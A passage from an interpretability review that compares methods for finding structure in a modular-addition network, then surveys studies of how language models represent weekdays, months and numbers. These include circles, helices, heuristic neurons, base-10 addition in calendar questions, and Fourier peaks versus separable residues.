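| Method | Criterion | What it recovers in modular addition | What the analyst must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | variance | planes of circles, with arbitrary axes; can mix frequencies | number of components |
| Local Interaction Basis | variance, then effect on the next layer | about the same frequencies as PCA, with fewer unused directions | layers to compare; cut-offs for dropping directions |
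| Neural tangent kernel | shared sensitivity to the weights | subspaces of the waves that the network uses | outputs and weights to include; number of eigenvectors |
| SAE | reconstruction and sparsity | in theory, tiles or one feature per answer | number of features; sparsity level |
| Crosscoder with interaction penalty | the same, plus one main feature per neuron | reconstruction fails above a share of about 60% | the same, plus penalty strength |
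| Parameter decomposition | few, simple weight components per input | in theory, waves in the output weights but single numbers in the embedding | number of components; balance between requirements |

The analyst also has to decide what the resulting directions mean. Bushnaq and colleagues labelled their features by expanding each one in ordinary Fourier waves over all 12,769 input pairs, and Lin compared eigenvectors with a list of waves known in advance. On a network trained to multiply, PCA could find the planes of the circles just as easily, because it doesn't use the order of the numbers. But to recognise the circles, the analyst would still have to think of ordering the numbers by their discrete logarithms.

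## Number representations in language models

Language models train mostly on text that has nothing to do with modular arithmetic, yet researchers have found circles and periodic waves in their representations of weekdays, months and numbers. It is harder to establish how the models use these structures, and an analyst who assumes the wrong period can miss the computation.

### Circles for weekdays and months

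Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles without looking for dates. They linked every pair of SAE features whose cosine similarity was above a threshold and treated each connected group as one candidate. This can recover a circle tiled by features because neighbouring tiles point in similar directions. For example, if seven features are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.62 and the most distant pairs have one of −0.90. A threshold of 0.5 still joins all seven into one group, because each feature is linked to its neighbours.

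For each group, they reconstructed the activations from that group's features alone and plotted the principal components. In GPT-2 small, the days of the week lay in order around a circle for one group, the months for another, and the years of the twentieth century for a third. Mistral 7B, a larger model, had circles for days and months. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components, because the first measured how strongly the group responded.

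Engels and colleagues also wanted a test that did not rely on recognising a circle by eye. They call a feature *irreducible* if no rotation or shift splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. A circle qualifies because its horizontal position carries information about its vertical position, whichever axes the analyst chooses. When they ranked 1,000 groups in GPT-2 by approximate versions of these criteria, the three circles came 9th, 15th and 28th. However, they had already found the circles by inspection, and they found few other groups they could interpret.

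### Intervening on the weekday circle

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 has both circles but answered only 8 and 10, about as many as expected from guessing, so a model can represent the days on a circle without being able to add to them.

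For the intervention, they reduced the activations at the starting day to five principal components and fitted a circular probe with period 7, or 12 for months. They then moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day. In Mistral, they also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

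The plane from the SAE features worked nearly as well as a probe fitted to the questions. After the intervention in layer 8 of Mistral, the original answer's logit minus the new answer's averaged −2.01 with the SAE plane and −2.58 with the probe, where lower is better. The SAE plane, which was learned without labels, transferred better between layers than the probe, which was fitted to labels. In layer 6, the SAE plane gave −2.32 and the layer-8 probe gave 0.03. Engels and colleagues still needed labels to locate the seven days within the SAE plane.

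These results are good evidence that the models read the starting day from a circle, but they don't show that the models find the answer by rotating around it. The intervention changes the starting day's token before the models copy the day to the final token, at around layers 15 to 17. Any method of adding two days would give a new answer after that change.

### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) propose that models represent numbers on a helix, a line combined with several circles, to do ordinary addition. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models' accuracy was 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%, respectively.

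A Fourier transform of GPT-J's activations over the numbers 0 to 360 had clear peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. (In the earlier notation, a wave with frequency k has a period of p/k.) For numbers below 100, the first principal component was also roughly a straight line. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the two patterns in one formula:

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)]

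The periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and linear regression gives the matrix C, which has one column for each of the nine functions. The list includes 100 partly because its Fourier component was large and partly because people write numbers in base 10. The numbers 37 and 87 have the same position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 because they end in the same digit, so only the line and the period-100 circle separate them. The period-2 circle is really two points, one for even numbers and one for odd, because its sine is zero at every whole number.

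To test the formula, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a problem with the wrong first number, replaced the activation at that number with the helix's prediction for the right one, and measured how much the correct answer's logit rose. They compared the helix with the same number of principal components, with the circles alone, and with a polynomial in a. The table gives the largest effect of each in any layer, as a percentage of the largest effect of inserting the whole correct activation:

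| Task | Helix | Circles | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| a modulo 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

The helix did best on addition and subtraction. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the formula can't fit just any data. But principal components did better on three of the six tasks, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the model may also represent numbers in ways the helix doesn't capture.

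At the final token, GPT-J's activations fit a helix for the sum a + b. In some layers, the helix's nine functions worked better than 27 principal components. Kantamneni and Tegmark divide the model's computation into stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for a and b to the final token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix for a + b, and later MLPs convert that helix into logits.

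"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" proposes that models add using the Clock algorithm, and treats the helix for the sum as compelling evidence. But the helix does not establish this, because any method of adding, including Pizza, would produce a helix for a + b if the model represents the answer the way it represents other numbers.

### Neurons as heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) analysed individual neurons in similar models. They argue instead that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern and together favour the right answer. A neuron may respond when a number or result falls in a certain range, has a certain remainder or matches a pattern of digits, or when the two inputs are equal. For example, one neuron in layer 30 most strongly promotes the tokens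 "5", "005" and "05", and they classify it under both a digit pattern and a range from 4 to 6.

Such neurons can together identify an answer even if none of them computes it. For example, if one neuron promotes results from 55 to 69 for 37 + 25 and another promotes results that end in 2, the only result both promote is 62.

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) asked whether a model uses the same neurons when an arithmetic problem is written in symbols, in words or as Python code. They tested three Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each format and operation, they ranked neurons by how much the answer's probability changed when they replaced a neuron's activation with its activation on another problem. The three formats' lists of top-ranked neurons overlapped most at about 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and less when the lists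 were longer. The most important neurons therefore tend to be shared across formats, while less important ones depend more on the format.

They also took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run to the failed one. For addition and subtraction, this corrected over 97% of the errors. The activations come from the token where the model gives its answer, so copying them may simply transfer the correct answer. Even so, this works only if the neurons encode answers similarly in both formats.

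### Do the two accounts conflict?

The helix account uses an input-side basis, in which activations are described as waves in a, b or a + b. The heuristics account describes individual neurons, which are axes on the activation side. The two accounts can therefore describe the same computation, just as each neuron in the modular-addition transformer had both a position in the layer and a main frequency.

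Many of the heuristics translate directly into waves. A neuron that fires when the result n ends in 2 has the activation

1/10 + (1/5) Σₖ cos(2πk(n − 2)/10) + (1/10) cos(π(n − 2)), for k = 1, 2, 3, 4

which contains waves with periods of 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2. A neuron that fires for ten consecutive results consists mostly of waves with periods longer than 10. In this basis, a remainder heuristic supplies the short periods and a range heuristic supplies the long ones. But the translation does not always simplify matters. A neuron that fires only when a = b depends on a − b and needs every frequency in equal amounts, so "the inputs are equal" is a much shorter description than a list of waves.

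The accounts disagree about how systematic the computation is. A model that rotates a helix should treat all pairs of numbers alike, whereas a collection of heuristics can have gaps where too few neurons respond. We could find out by checking whether the heuristic neurons write to the circles in an organised way, which researchers have since done for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B in a study of questions about dates.

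### Base-10 addition in calendar questions

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It does not add modulo 12 on a circle of months, which would be the natural hypothesis. The researchers tested questions about months, weekdays and the 24-hour clock, with ordinary addition for comparison.

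The model's errors suggest that it does not answer month questions by rotating around a circle. It answered 100% of the questions correctly when the sum stayed within one cycle, but only 55% when the answer wrapped around. If the model used rotation, four months after November should be no harder than four months after January.

Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which learns a subspace by intervening on it, to find where the addition happens. They could change the starting month and the number of months separately at the final token just before the MLP in layer 18, and the answer just after it. They found the same for weekdays and hours.

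They then copied the answer from "six months after August" into an unrelated addition problem, and the model tended to output 14. Over 60% of such transfers from month questions gave the expected sum, counting cases where the model added an extra 100, and none gave a month. The sums 3 and 15 both correspond to March but produced different numbers. For questions that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the transfer still gave the correct sum 63% of the time. Many errors therefore arose after the addition, when the model had to convert the sum into a month.

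To identify the waves, Feucht and colleagues fitted linear probes for the sine and cosine of 2π(a + b)/T on ordinary addition problems, for every period T from 1 to 150. The probes recovered periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20 especially well, along with longer periods such as 50 and 100. Feucht and colleagues then used these probes to steer the model's answers to calendar questions. For "four months after March", whose sum is 7, setting each wave to the angle for 6 should change the answer from July to June. They used periods of 2, 5 and 10 for weekdays, those plus 20 and 50 for months and hours, and all five plus 100 for ordinary addition.

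On average, the steered model gave most of its probability to the intended answer in all four tasks. The probes were trained without any calendar questions, so they could not have been fitted to the labels of those tasks. But Feucht and colleagues had to make the waves ten times their normal size, and the results varied between questions. Steering worked for "seven months after January" but largely failed for "three months after January". The waves in this layer are clearly relevant but may not determine the answer alone.

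The weekday results also depend on how the model numbers the days, which remains unclear. The transfers to addition fit best with Monday as 5, while the steering worked best with Saturday as 0. Feucht and colleagues chose both numberings after seeing results and say that this part is messy.

### Neurons grouped by period

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 of the neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer. They selected neurons whose output weights pointed strongly into the subspace for the sum, and then set either these neurons or all the others in the layer to zero. The calendar figures below are for questions that add at most one full cycle:

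| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 neurons kept | The 28 neurons zeroed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

The neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within a group, each neuron's activation repeats with that period as the sum increases, and its output weights point into the plane of the probe with the same period. For "four hours after 18:00", the outputs of the period-5 neurons add up to a vector at the angle for 22 modulo 5, and the outputs of the period-2, period-10 and period-20 groups do the same for their own periods.

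The two period-2 neurons are the best evidence that the heuristic and Fourier accounts are compatible. One of them responds when an even number plus an odd number gives an odd sum. This response is a heuristic as Nikankin and colleagues define it, and it is also half of a wave with period 2. Zeroing both neurons moved probability from the correct answer to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity, as expected under either account.

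Llama's MLPs can also combine two inputs directly, because each neuron multiplies two quantities, one of which first passes through a nonlinear function. On the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons multiplied a quantity that depended mainly on the starting hour by one that depended mainly on the number of hours to add. These neurons can form products of the two inputs, which Clock requires. In ordinary addition, however, both quantities depended on both inputs in all 28 neurons, so the network may not combine its inputs the same way in every task.

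### Why a period of 7 would mislead

Feucht and colleagues found the weekday circle at the starting day's token in layer after layer, and a circle for the answer at the final token from about layers 22 to 25. At layer 18, where the two inputs combine, a probe with period 7 found no clear circle, although interventions on that layer could change the answer almost perfectly. An analyst who expected weekday arithmetic to use a period of 7 could take the two circles as support and reasonably conclude that the model rotates from one to the other. The same analyst might decide that nothing relevant happens at layer 18.

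The findings of Engels and colleagues are compatible with this, since they intervened on the starting day before the model did the addition. Their weekday circle represents the input, which the model later converts into a number. A concept can therefore have a different period from the computation that uses it.

Base 10 also leaves part of the model's behaviour unexplained. Waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 depend only on a number's last digit. Two sums that differ by 10 have the same last digit but always correspond to different weekdays, because 10 is not a multiple of 7. Feucht and colleagues asked the model 98 weekday questions, combining every starting day with every number of days from 1 to 14. If the model numbers the days consecutively, we calculate that a rule based only on the last digit of the sum could answer at most 68 correctly. The model answered 70 correctly, so it must use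 some further information about the sum, even though steering it towards seven nearby targets required only the last digit.

### Peaks without separable residues

The studies of the helix and of calendar questions both found periods of 2, 5 and 10. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at the same periods in the number embeddings of every language model they examined, including non-transformers, and in older word embeddings. The same peaks appear in a count of how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. A peak can therefore reflect only how often numbers occur in text, not anything about arithmetic.

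Fu and colleagues distinguish such peaks from *separable residues*, which a linear classifier can use to read off a number's remainder. They prove that a peak is necessary for separability but not sufficient. This is because the total Fourier power at period T and its harmonics measures only how far apart the average embeddings of the T remainder classes are, not how widely the embeddings within each class are spread.

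Their proof uses embeddings with a single coordinate:

e(n) = A · (n mod T) + B · ⌊n/T⌋

where ⌊n/T⌋ is n divided by T and rounded down. Take the numbers 0 to 9 with T = 2 and A = 1. If B = 0, the even numbers are all at 0 and the odd numbers are all at 1, so one threshold separates them perfectly. If B = 3, the ten numbers are at 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 10, 12 and 13, and even and odd alternate. The best threshold now classifies only six of the ten correctly. Yet the averages of the two classes are still exactly 1 apart, so the power at period 2 has not changed.

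Trained models can also have Fourier peaks when a probe cannot recover the remainders. Fu and colleagues trained several models, most with about 300 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens of text. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probe for remainders modulo 10 scored 85 on a transformer. It was at chance on an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, even though the LSTM had more Fourier power at period 10. The probe was also at chance on a transformer trained on text in which random numbers had replaced the originals at the same overall frequencies, though the Fourier peaks remained.

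They then trained transformers only on addition. The tokeniser splits long numbers into blocks of three digits. A circular probe for remainders modulo 10 was 84% accurate on embeddings from a model trained on sums of numbers with up to nine digits, but only 11% accurate on embeddings from a model trained on three-digit sums, where guessing gives 10%.

With nine digits, each block of the answer is the sum of two blocks and a possible carry, modulo 1,000, so the task contains modular addition. The three-digit task included only sums below 1,000, so no sum wrapped around and nothing in the task favored a circular representation. One three-digit model learned to answer new problems correctly even though remainders were not separable in its embeddings. But the three-digit models also lacked the expected peaks, so they are not another case of a peak without separability, and the LSTM is the clearer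 example.

Large pretrained models have both. On the same scale, linear probes on their number embeddings scored:

| Model | Modulo 2 | Modulo 5 | Modulo 10 | Modulo 3 | Modulo 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 99 | 99 | 100 | −4 | −9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 34 | −7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | −10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 84 |

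Llama 3 8B's number embeddings contain no readable information about numbers modulo 7, which fits the finding that a closely related model uses base 10 to answer weekday questions. DeepSeek-V3's number embeddings do contain this information, so larger models may work differently.

Fu and colleagues use their result to criticise earlier work, including the study by Nanda and colleagues, for inferring modular structure from Fourier peaks. The criticism is fair for conclusions based on a spectrum alone, but it does little to weaken the main claim of Nanda and colleagues, who also relied on the output weights and on ablations. Separable residues are also limited evidence, because a probe can decode a remainder that the model never uses.

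### Comparison with the toy network

An analyst can run the modular-addition transformer on all 12,769 possible inputs. Kantamneni and Tegmark could run all 10,000 of their addition problems, but these are a tiny part of what a language model can receive, and the wording around the numbers matters. Feucht and colleagues found that accuracy on month questions fell from 81% to 19% when the questions were reworded to ask when a pregnant woman would give birth. The 28 neurons still mattered for that wording, but nobody can test them on every possible wording.

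The toy network also has a known target, whereas a language model learns to predict whatever text comes next. Researchers impose a target by choosing arithmetic questions, and often keep only those that the model answers correctly. Naganna and colleagues identified their neurons this way, and Kantamneni and Tegmark did the same in their patching tests. This makes it easier to find the mechanism behind correct answers, but it can hide gaps in the model's heuristics.

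No one has explained a language model's loss on these questions as fully as the toy network's. When Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 neurons in the toy network with simple formulas, the loss rose by only 3%. Tests in language models measure accuracy or the change in a few logits, and they leave most of the model running normally. In the calendar study, keeping only 28 neurons in layer 18 preserved most of the accuracy, but every other layer remained intact. Feucht and colleagues also do not explain how the later layers turn 14 into February, the step where the model makes many of its mistakes.
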